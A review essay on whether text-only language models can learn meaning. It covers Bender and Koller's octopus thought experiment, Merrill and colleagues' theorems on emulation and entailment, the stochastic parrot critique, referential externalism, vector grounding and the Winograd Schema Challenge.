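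Finally, an angry bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she is talking about, and A would discover the deception if she had time.

Unlike Searle's man in the room, Bender and Koller's octopus eventually gives a wrong answer. Bender and Koller therefore make a claim about how a system trained only on text will perform, as well as about what it can learn. Anyone can check the claim about performance by asking a chatbot how to fend off a bear, and today's chatbots readily offer advice. But the test measures more than a grasp of meaning, because A's request also calls for reasoning and creative problem solving, as Bender and Koller acknowledge. A fluent English speaker on the other island might fail it too.

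The story is persuasive partly because so little useful text passes through the cable. Two castaways chatting about their evenings have few reasons to explain what a rope is or how to drive off a bear. But a model's training text includes manuals, encyclopedias and survival guides. Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant because the octopus may listen for as long as he wants. This answers the objection that more small talk would help, but it doesn't show that all kinds of text are equally uninformative.

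### Java code and unlabelled photographs

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data doesn't include a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a machine, or sample inputs and outputs for any program. After training, someone gives the model a program and asks what the program outputs.

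They also imagine a model trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. The model must then answer a question about a new picture, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. In another version, the model reads that Kim looked at a picture and said "What a cute dog!", and has to point to the part of the picture Kim meant.

Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is their point. Someone who has learned the meaning of Java can execute Java code, and someone who has learned English can answer questions about pictures. The model can do neither because its training data leave out how programs run and what English words refer to.

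The Java case is the better test of what text can teach. A program's output is usually more text, so a model could pass without a camera or any other new kind of input. Published code probably does reveal something about how it runs. Programmers choose names such as "total" and "isEmpty", and write comments explaining what a line does. These names and comments can't replace a compiler, but they depend on what the code does when it runs.

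The photographs raise the question of reference more directly. Even without labels, a learner might still be able to match the photographs to the sentences. If dogs often appear near grass and rarely near teapots in both, a learner could use many such patterns to guess which word goes with which shape. Researchers have since run experiments on whether this works in practice.

### What children need

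Bender and Koller also dispute the belief that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite a 1976 study in which Catherine Snow and colleagues mentioned that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl showed that babies in English-speaking homes could learn to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

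Other studies suggest that joint attention is crucial for learning language. In joint attention, a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know that they do. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned names for objects from a person who shared their attention, but not from a voice behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar found that toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers more often named whatever the child was already looking at. Bender and Koller conclude that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that "we should not expect machines to do so either".

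The studies are good evidence that young children learn from other people, but the inference from children to machines is weak. Television shows pictures along with speech, so the children who learned nothing from it had access to much more than form. They lacked someone to interact with. The babies Kuhl studied also failed to learn a distinction between speech sounds, which is part of the form of a language. Language models learn a great deal about form from recorded text, with nobody sharing their attention, so they do not have the babies' limitation on the one point where the comparison is easy to check.

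### What Bender and Koller conceded

The paper is more moderate than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller wrote that BERT had probably learned "something about meaning", in the sense that syntax and word similarity also capture something about it. They concluded that large language models learn "some reflection of meaning" in linguistic form, which is very useful in applications. They also accepted that a model that had not learned meaning might score highly on tests that do not demand perfection.

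Bender and Koller excluded several kinds of data from their argument. They wrote that collections of reading-comprehension questions go beyond form because the data specify how pieces of text are related in meaning, for example that one sentence follows from another. A sufficiently sophisticated model might therefore learn some aspects of meaning from them. The exception also covers conversations with a record of whether each exchange succeeded, and text with images.

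Bender and Koller's most important concession concerns unit tests, short pieces of code that programmers write to check other code. A test might specify that a function must return 4 when its input is 2. GitHub contains many unit tests, and Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java from them. They called this partial grounding and added that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests.

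These concessions make it hard to say where form ends. A reading-comprehension exercise with its answer key is a string of characters, and so is a unit test. Bender and Koller say that such data go beyond form because people have explicitly marked how some strings relate to others. But school workbooks, quizzes and code repositories on the web contain the same kind of marking, and text-only models are trained on them too. So if explicitly marked text can teach some meaning, a language model's ordinary training text may do so as well, unless the model needs a developer's help to recognise the marks, which is a question about learning methods.

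Developers tune chatbots with examples and rankings that resemble the records of successful conversation Bender and Koller excluded, so a strict test of their claim has to use a base model, which hasn't been tuned this way.

### Whether the conclusion follows from the definition

On one reading, "learning meaning" requires a model to have its own link to coconuts and bears. A text-only model has never encountered either, so the conclusion that it cannot learn meaning follows almost immediately from the definition and the description of the training data. But this is only a claim about what learning meaning consists of, so it implies nothing about how the model will answer when A asks about the bear.

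On the other reading, learning meaning is acquiring what a system needs to behave like someone who has the link. The definition alone can't settle whether text is enough for this, because data about only one side of a relation may still reveal a lot about the other. Suppose someone who understands addition receives an endless list of true sums, written in an unknown script with a different symbol for each whole number from zero up. One symbol changes nothing when added, so it must be zero. Among the rest, only one is never the sum of two symbols other than zero, so it must be one. One plus one gives two, and the reader can identify every later number by continuing to add one.

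If the list also covers negative numbers, the reader can never tell which symbol means 3 and which means −3, because swapping every number with its negative turns each true sum into another true sum. The list still gives the reader enough to complete every sum correctly in the unknown script.

Natural language is much messier than addition, and this reader already knew what addition was. A defender of Bender and Koller can reasonably say that the octopus starts with no such knowledge. Harnad thought codebreakers were a poor model for learning a first language for the same reason. But the dispute is then about how much a learner must start with and how much it can learn from text, which are questions of fact that defining meaning does not settle.

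Bender and Koller argue that the performance of a system without meaning would eventually break down, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and the system would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A pocket calculator can do far more sums than anyone could store in it, because it follows a general procedure. A language model might also learn general procedures from text, and then its ability to give new replies would not show whether it has meaning in the sense of M.

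Their treatment of translation shows how easily the argument moves between the two readings. In 2020, researchers were training translation models on separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admitted that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if such models became as accurate as models trained on translated sentences. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. It might not, but if every success leads to the same reply, the performance claim has no content left. (How translation and the other tests turned out is a matter for a later section.)

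### A theorem about assertions

The concession about unit tests led Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues to a mathematical version of the argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They accept that a system without grounding cannot understand language if meaning is defined as referring to things in the world. They ask whether it could at least emulate understanding, which Bender and Koller had also denied.

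Merrill and colleagues give the learner an assertion oracle, an imaginary source of true answers about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A unit test such as "assert 2+2 == 4" provides this information for one pair. The learner uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. It has emulated the language if these representations and the context are always enough to determine, without further queries to the oracle, whether any two expressions have the same value.

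Emulation is possible when a language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, the learner can represent "2+2" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order ("0", "1", "2" and so on) and asking the oracle whether each equals "2+2". The first match is the fifth string, "4", so the learner stores the number 5. It also stores 5 for "3+1", but 6 for "2+3". By comparing the stored numbers, the learner can tell which expressions share a value, but it still has no information that "4" is the number of legs a horse has.

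Variables break transparency. In the program "x = 2; x + 6", the value of "x" depends on an earlier line, and it may have a different value elsewhere. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages around an unknown M, which can be any whole number or infinity. Each program in these languages prints either the answer to "is n less than M?" for some number n, or "True". The learner has to determine for which n these two outputs are the same. Suppose it queries the oracle about three numbers.

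| Question: does "n < M" have the same value as "True"? | Answer | What M can still be |
|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | yes | 6 or more, or infinity |
| n = 100 | yes | 101 or more, or infinity |
| n = 1,000,000 | yes | 1,000,001 or more, or infinity |

If the learner stops here, it has received the same answers whether M is 1,000,001 or infinity, so it stores the same representations in both cases. But "1,000,001 < M" is false in the first case and true in the second, so whatever the learner concludes will be wrong in one of them. If it asks about a larger number, the same problem arises for a larger finite M, so no finite number of questions is enough to emulate every language in the family.

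The proof is valid, but its standard is very demanding. One method must work for every possible M, the learner must finish asking questions before it sees the n on which it will be tested, and a single error in any context counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues point out that a limit on n makes the problem easy. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can learn what it needs in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. They also acknowledge that people can be competent in a language while making mistakes, and suggest that future work allow for this.

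An experienced programmer with a body, eyes and a perfect knowledge of Python would fail in the same way if they had only the oracle's answers, so the learner's difficulty has little to do with grounding in the ordinary sense. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, which any agent needs to understand the language. A person would usually get the key by being told what M is, and text can convey that too.

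Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they think a similar result is likely. They have some good reasons to think so. The value of a word such as "that" often depends on what a speaker is pointing at, which their model leaves out. Text also comes from many authors who believe different things. In an appendix, they show that if the oracle confirms an equality whenever at least one author would accept it, then even unlimited answers may not determine which expressions are equivalent. Real text is less helpful than the original oracle in these respects. But authors also define words, describe situations and correct each other, which makes text more helpful than an oracle that can only compare two expressions. Merrill and colleagues allow for such additional information, but their theorem does not cover it.

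*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) followed with an experiment. GPT-2-style and RoBERTa-style models, trained only on expressions in a strongly transparent logical language, could consistently evaluate the expressions and compare their values. They had more difficulty when values depended on context. This supports the idea that transparency matters for real models as well as ideal ones, and shows that at least some meaning, in the sense of values, can be learned from form in a simple language. The difficulty with context is less informative about the limits of text, because the models were small and the theorem requires perfection.

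### The stochastic parrot, and Bender's position since

The argument's most famous phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). The paper is mostly about the risks of building ever larger models, including environmental harm, financial cost and the use of poorly documented training data. In one passage, they describe a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance.

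Bender and colleagues rely on the 2020 argument for their claim about meaning, so the phrase "stochastic parrot" is not independent support for it. They also explain why the output is convincing. People who talk to each other build a shared picture of the situation, and they do the same when they read a machine's text. But the word "haphazardly" goes beyond what Bender and Koller had argued, because a system that has learned a useful reflection of meaning might produce text that is not haphazard at all. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the critique has been refuted on some readings and remains valid on others because nobody defined it clearly. This seems right, since the phrase can be read as a description of what a model learns from or as a prediction of how good its output will be, and evidence about the output bears only on the prediction.

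Bender, Costello and colleagues discussed the metaphor's influence in a 2025 interview article, focusing on the harms that careless comparisons between machines and people can hide. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about the book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender again said that languages have form and meaning and that language models manipulate only form. She said that readers imagine a mind behind the text by reflex, but that there are only numbers. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she repeated that this mind does not exist and mentioned that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers for these systems. In 2020, she and Koller had treated some specially prepared data of this general sort as more than pure form.

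Bender's recent writing gives less weight to performance. In 2020, Bender and Koller said that a system that had learned the meaning of Java would know how to execute it, so failure to do so counted as evidence that the system had not learned the meaning. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system "intelligent". They are discussing intelligence rather than meaning, and they still expect AI products to deliver less than their sellers promise. But if the same view were applied to understanding, it would be a constitutive claim.

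Bender has also changed how she writes about SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of language tests. In 2020, Bender and Koller reasoned that a system which captures meaning should do well on many different tasks, and called SuperGLUE "a good step in this direction". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites it as an example of how people came to treat a variety of tasks as a proxy for generality, which encouraged unsupported claims of general "natural language understanding". Someone can value a set of tests and still object to what people conclude from the scores, but Bender no longer presents success across many tasks as a sign that a system has captured meaning.

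## The case that text carries enough of the world

Bender and Koller's argument depends on the claim that expressions alone carry too little information for a learner to work out what they mean. Some opponents reply that text contains much more information about the world than it seems to, because the people who wrote it lived in that world. Others reply that meaning, reference or thought needs less contact with the world than Bender and Koller assumed. The two replies are independent and face different objections.

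### The company a word keeps

In 1954, the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with different meanings also differ in the contexts where they occur. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in nearly the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not. Three years later, the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The study of word meaning through these contexts is called distributional semantics.

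Its simplest method is counting. The invented numbers below show how often three words occur near three others in some collection of text.

| Word | Near "play" | Near "string" | Near "dig" |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| cello | 35 | 32 | 0 |
| spade | 2 | 1 | 45 |

Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 if two words have the same pattern of contexts and 0 if they share none. For "violin" and "cello" it is 0.995, and for "violin" and "spade" it is about 0.05. A program can therefore work out from text alone which two of these words belong together. But the measure is crude, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts and so look alike. Bender and Koller accepted that word similarity captures something about meaning.

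### Predicting text that people wrote about a world

A more ambitious argument is based on prediction. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To predict the name well, a model would have to work out who committed the crime.

The loss on a single word illustrates the same point. Suppose a text reads, "Ann put the key in the red box, then moved it to the blue one. In the morning she found it in the", and the next word is "blue". A model that registers only that the text mentions two boxes might give each colour a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that keeps track of the key might give "blue" 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Training therefore favours keeping track of the key, because doing so lowers the loss.

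Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, defend this line of thought against the slogan that language models "can only predict next-tokens". They treat next-token prediction as a way of learning which strings belong to the language. A sceptic could accept this, because it concerns only form. More importantly, they argue that centuries of writing, experiment and research have put a great deal of knowledge into texts, and that people can use this knowledge as evidence for more knowledge even if they never saw the things it concerns. For example, people learn most of what they know about black holes this way.

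Scientists often infer causes from the traces they leave. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They also cite mathematical results showing that one series of measurements can sometimes reveal the shape of a system with several dimensions. For example, a record of a pendulum's position also gives its velocity, through the differences between successive readings. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the structure of proteins. It was never shown a zinc ion, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. The ion left a trace in the structures AlphaFold learned from, much as the world leaves traces in text.

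These examples show that a model can learn more from data than the data explicitly contain, but they don't show that it can learn enough about the world from text. AlphaFold learned from precise measurements of physical structures, while text records what people found worth saying. Writers rarely mention obvious facts, such as that the president's left foot goes with him when he travels to Washington.

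A second problem is that training rewards good predictions however the model makes them. In the story about Ann, the rule "name the box mentioned last" works as well as keeping track of the key. That rule would fail if the text said that Ann moved the key to the blue box because it was stronger than the red one. A model that understood the situation would handle both versions, but the advantage may be small. If only one word in a thousand depends on that understanding, reducing the loss on that word by 0.64 lowers the average loss by about 0.0006. Training might eventually pick up many such small gains, especially once the model has learned grammar and common phrases, but nothing guarantees that it will. Gomes and Shyam themselves note that larger models and more data lower the loss in a regular way, but that performance on reasoning tests is much harder to infer from the loss.

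Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, draw the opposite conclusion from the success of language models. They hold that prediction does not need grounding, even for a signal as complex as language, and cite models passing the Turing test as proof. Passing the test is good evidence that prediction doesn't need sensory contact, but not that successful models lack an internal account of the situations they write about, because a model could produce the same output with or without one. Experiments on models' internal states, which a later section covers, are a better way to tell.

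### Words that refer to nothing

Even if a text-only model can't connect "coconut" to coconuts, it may not need such a connection for every word. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people understand "justice" and "wit", which have no obvious referent. People can also imagine things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that can't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. They can reason that a King of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio, though there is no such king. Knowing the referent is not enough either. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both names for a long time without realising this.

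Concrete words are more like abstract words than they seem. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so Piantadosi and Hill infer that the things the word refers to cannot determine the concept. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people immediately understood that they could use them to buy stamps.

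This is a version of conceptual role theory, which locates the meaning of "stamp" mainly in its relations to concepts such as "letter", "payment" and "delivery". Similarly, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to each other, and people can use it sensibly without being able to say what any of the three ultimately is. If meaning works like this, whether a language model has it depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill therefore think nobody can show that a model lacks meaning just by describing its training data or objective, as Bender and Koller try to do.

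Their own claim is moderate. They regard reference as an optional part of a word's conceptual role, which matters for some words and not for others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like, and think perception and action might produce the richest understanding. But they compare the octopus to people who did not yet know that water is H₂O. Those people knew less about water than chemists do now, but their word for it still had meaning.

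However, words without referents usually depend on words that have them. Nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but people have seen aphids and accordions. Harnad could accept all of these examples, because he thought people could build most of their vocabulary out of a small grounded part. The examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent of its own, but not that a whole language could have meaning if none of its words were connected to anything outside it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* makes the related point that even inferentialist theories, which explain meaning through inference, need some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat", and the listener then acts on it.

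A symbol's role can also fit more than one meaning. A list of sums, for example, doesn't determine which symbol means 3 and which means −3. In logic, an operation on the symbols A and B that gives A only when both inputs are A is "and" if A means "true", but "or" if A means "false". A language with more words and more relations between them will leave fewer ambiguities of this kind, though nobody has shown that English leaves none.

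### Reading entailment off the probabilities of sentences

Entailment is the most basic inferential relation between sentences. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Bender and Koller thought that data which explicitly mark such relations go beyond form. But Harris had suggested that linguists could study meaning through records of which sentences occur together. Using a similar idea, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, if speakers behave in certain ways, entailment can be recovered from text in which nobody has marked it.

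Merrill and colleagues begin with a simple speaker, who picks at random from the sentences they believe to be true. Suppose a third of speakers have no cat, a third have one and a third have two. The only sentences are "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats", and "a cat" means at least one. Each speaker says two sentences in a row. Only the owners of two cats can say "I have two cats", and they choose between two true sentences each time, so the probability of hearing "I have two cats. I have a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The probability of hearing "I have two cats" twice is the same. Merrill and colleagues prove that, for such speakers, following one sentence with another is as likely as repeating the first if and only if the first entails the second.

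In the other direction, "I have a cat. I have two cats" again has a probability of 1/12, but "I have a cat" said twice has a probability of 5/12, because the owners of one cat always say it. The probabilities differ, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". A learner could discover both facts by counting pairs of sentences, without ever seeing a cat.

Real people do not pick true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. After "I have two cats", someone might well add "One is orange". They are unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which tells the listener nothing new. Merrill and colleagues model such a speaker, who has already said x, with the formula

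p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here w is what the speaker believes, I is the information that y adds for a listener who has heard x, c is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α is how much the speaker cares about being informative. If x entails y, then y adds nothing and only its cost matters. The same is true when someone says y twice. The test compares these two situations, and uses the probability of stopping as a common yardstick. In the formula below, xy is the text in which y follows x, and $ marks the end of a text. For any speaker of this kind, x entails y if and only if

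p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The next table applies the test with invented probabilities. In each case, x is "I have two cats", and the score is the natural logarithm of the first ratio divided by the second.

| Second sentence, y | y after x, relative to stopping | y after y, relative to stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| One is orange | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.0 |

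A score of zero indicates entailment, though according to an erratum it can also occur when the second sentence nearly contradicts the first. Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general result, which does not require speakers to follow Grice's principles. If differences in meaning always affect the probability of some text, some rule must connect the probabilities to entailment. But the proof doesn't provide the rule, and a computer may not be able to carry it out.

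These theorems concern an ideal model that knows the true probability of every text. Estimating these probabilities by counting quickly becomes impractical as sentences get longer. Merrill and colleagues calculate that four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount used for GPT-3, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on exact repetitions such as "I have a cat. I have a cat", which are so rare that poor estimates of them hardly affect the average loss. A model can therefore predict ordinary text very well and still fail the test. Merrill and colleagues could extract entailment to some extent in their own experiment, but they used a simple model trained on an artificial language with three possible worlds and perfectly cooperative speakers.

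In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used existing collections of English sentence pairs for which people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other (entailment). The scores separated pairs with entailment from pairs without it better than chance, though imperfectly, and generally did so better in models that predicted text better. But the theory implies lower scores for pairs with entailment, and on these collections those pairs had higher scores. For sentences built around "and" and "or", the direction implied by the theory worked better.

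To find out why, Merrill, Wu and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and other sources, and checked how often the first five already entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% to 1.88% of cases, depending on the source. By their rough estimate, a speaker who avoids redundancy would write such a sentence at most a few times in 100,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Repetition accounted for 44% of the redundant sentences, and summaries or conclusions for 36%.

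Speakers may repeat themselves because they expect listeners to miss things. However, a version of the test designed to cancel out this effect still gave reversed scores. Merrill and colleagues think explanations are a more promising answer, since a listener who has heard the reasons finds the conclusion easier to take in, which reduces the effort of stating it. This could reverse the scores, but it doesn't yet account for the difference between "and" and "or". They also acknowledge that the models might misjudge some probabilities, particularly because networks of this type tend to copy earlier text.

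The 2024 results support the view that real models' predictions are sensitive to entailment, but not the theorem's explanation of why. Once the direction is reversed, less interesting explanations are also possible. A sentence that follows from another often shares its topic and some of its words, and a model could assign it a high probability for that reason alone.

### Names that reach further than their users

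Even if a model did get every inference right, its words might still not be about anything in particular. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet has discovered chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water" and draw the same inferences. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This is a serious objection to the idea that conceptual role alone determines what words refer to.

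However, Putnam's case also suggests how a text-only model might refer to water. The speakers on the two planets have identical beliefs, but their word "water" refers to different liquids because people on each planet were dealing with a different liquid as the word came into use. The view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply it to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*.

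In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?", Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine ants that happen to trace a pattern in the sand resembling the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student named Luke sends a text message with the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article with the same mistake, so his only substantial belief about Peano is false and better describes Gödel. Luke's word still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

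This account of names comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an initial "baptism" after which speakers pass the name from one to the next. Putnam added that speakers often defer to experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them calls an elm a beech, they are mistaken, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches.

A model trained on the article Luke read has no more contact with Peano than he does. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this lack of experience is no special obstacle to referring to him. The model's training data are strings "with natural histories", and these histories can connect a word to its referent even if the model has no access to them. The important question is then whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of this, but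 they do not claim to have settled it.

Kripke's theory gives a reason to doubt that a language model's words refer. He required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain of use that links the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen convincingly reject the demand that speakers have an accurate description of the referent in mind, since Luke has none. But the intention to use a word as others do is a much weaker requirement, and it isn't obvious whether a language model meets even that.

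The conclusion is also narrow, because Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words refer and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Even a photocopy of Luke's message would contain a name for Peano. Their argument answers the claim that words from a text-only model are necessarily empty, but it provides little evidence that the model understands them. It also implies nothing about performance, since Luke's word refers to Peano even though the one thing Luke believes about Peano is false.

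### What could ground a vector

Externalism explains how words in a model's output could refer, but a model computes with vectors. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* how these vectors could be about anything. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, which Rhee (2026) sets out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
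|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it stands for |
| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and perception or action |
| Relational | Words and other words |
| Communicative | What the people in a conversation understand |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge |

Much of the dispute about language models mixes up different kinds of grounding. Looking up facts in a database improves a chatbot's epistemic grounding, for example, but doesn't give it sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly interested in referential grounding. According to Rhee, they argue that it doesn't require direct contact with the world, but that relations between words are not enough for it. They say a state must carry information about something in the world and have the function of carrying that information because of how it was selected.

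The second condition makes mistakes possible. A fuel gauge can be wrong because someone built it to show how much fuel is left, whereas tree rings carry information about a tree's age but have no function to fail at. In a language model, training does the selecting. According to Gomes and Shyam, human feedback is important to Coelho Mollo and Millière's case that current models can overcome the problem. Raters' rankings convey very little information about the world, but on this theory they don't have to. If raters prefer true answers, their rankings favour internal states that track the facts, even if the information itself came from pretraining. The weak point is that raters can't always recognise a true answer and may prefer a pleasing one.

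Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult written material and interpret it, or prompt a language model and interpret the output. The human route also has a separate arrow for direct experience, which the model's route lacks. They conclude that the model relies on content that people have already grounded, and that its apparent competence derives from their experience.

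Under one definition, an answer is sound if an ideally well-informed person could draw all its claims from reliable material. Any other answer is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. A model that repeats an error from a trusted source is therefore not hallucinating. This standard is useful for judging a reference tool, but it compares the model's answers with human sources, not directly with the world.

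Mandelkern and Linzen could accept most of this analysis. They too think that a model's words refer to things because people dealt with those things directly. Luke also relies on content that others have grounded, yet few people would say that he has merely circumvented the problem of referring to Peano. But Luke has experience of many other things, and the disagreement is largely about whether a system can refer to things if it inherits all of its connections to the world.

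Rhee takes a middle position. He thinks both sides too often picture reference as a hook between one word and one thing. People judge that someone is referring to Paris by whether that person can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about the city, since they cannot inspect a hook in the person's mind. Rhee calls the descriptions, memories, inferences and social uses behind such abilities a "referential profile". People's dealings with the world shape how they write, and training turns the resulting patterns into numbers that affect what the model does. He concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, without human perception, memory or understanding.

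A word's profile, which consists largely of inferences and other relations, helps explain how a model can use "Paris" appropriately across contexts, which a history of use does not explain. But Twin Earth is a problem for profiles too, because speakers on the two planets could have the same profile for "water". Rhee avoids this problem by using the profile to explain how a model uses a word and relying mainly on the word's causal history to connect it to the world.

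### A thinker without senses

In all these accounts of reference, somebody at the start of the chain has perceived something. The philosopher David Chalmers went further in "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" (2023), arguing that there could be a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. About a thousand years ago, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in empty space, with no sensations, and argued that he would still be aware of his own existence. A pure thinker might also do arithmetic or logic, since neither seems to be about anything one has to see or touch.

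If such a being is possible, lacking senses does not by itself rule out thought or understanding. The argument therefore challenges the constitutive claim, and the embodiment thesis in particular. It requires only that a pure thinker be possible, not that one has ever existed or could develop naturally. Dreyfus's reply that even Madeleine had a body that moved around in the world does not answer this argument, because he was discussing what a person needs to learn.

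However, it is hard to assess whether a thinker without senses is possible. Everyone who tries to imagine one has had senses since birth, and may be giving it abilities that depend on them. Even if there were a person who had never sensed anything, nobody could ask them a question to check. Someone who believes that all concepts ultimately come from experience will deny that a being without experience could have the concept of a number.

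Even people who accept that pure thinkers are possible may believe that such beings could think about only some things. Understanding "seven is prime" without senses is easier to imagine than understanding "the coconut is ripe", and most of what people say to each other is more like the second sentence. A text-only model, unlike a pure thinker, has an input, and that input contains many descriptions of coconuts. But the possibility of pure thinkers gives no reason to believe that a being without senses could make use of these descriptions.

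## Do passed language tests show understanding or shortcuts?

Researchers have used tests to measure how well real systems handle ordinary sentences, which theorems about ideal speakers and thought experiments about pure thinkers do not show. A high score is hard to interpret because the model may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on one test for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

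### A test built to defeat word statistics

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that shortcuts were supposed to fail. It uses pairs of sentences like the earlier pair about the ladder and the shed. The best-known example begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". A rule that ignores this one word, such as "pick the nearest noun", gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis.

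Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the switch helps make the test "Google-proof", because "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely not help much". To do better than guessing, a program would have to work out what was going on, for example that one object doesn't fit in another because the first is too big or the second too small. They also ruled out pairs that gave the answer away. For example, in "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program only has to know that pills can't be pregnant.

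Levesque and colleagues did not think a machine needed a body to pass their test, and they thought typed English was enough for it to show intelligence. But they expected that success would most likely come from explicitly represented knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on. They were willing to accept ("so be it") that statistics over large corpora might work better.

The only Winograd Schema Challenge competition took place in 2016. Its opening round used 60 ambiguous pronouns from existing texts, which are easier to collect than true schemas, and the best of six programs got 58% right. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that most of the other programs contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. According to the organisers' web page, New York University's *The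 Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the second round did not go ahead.

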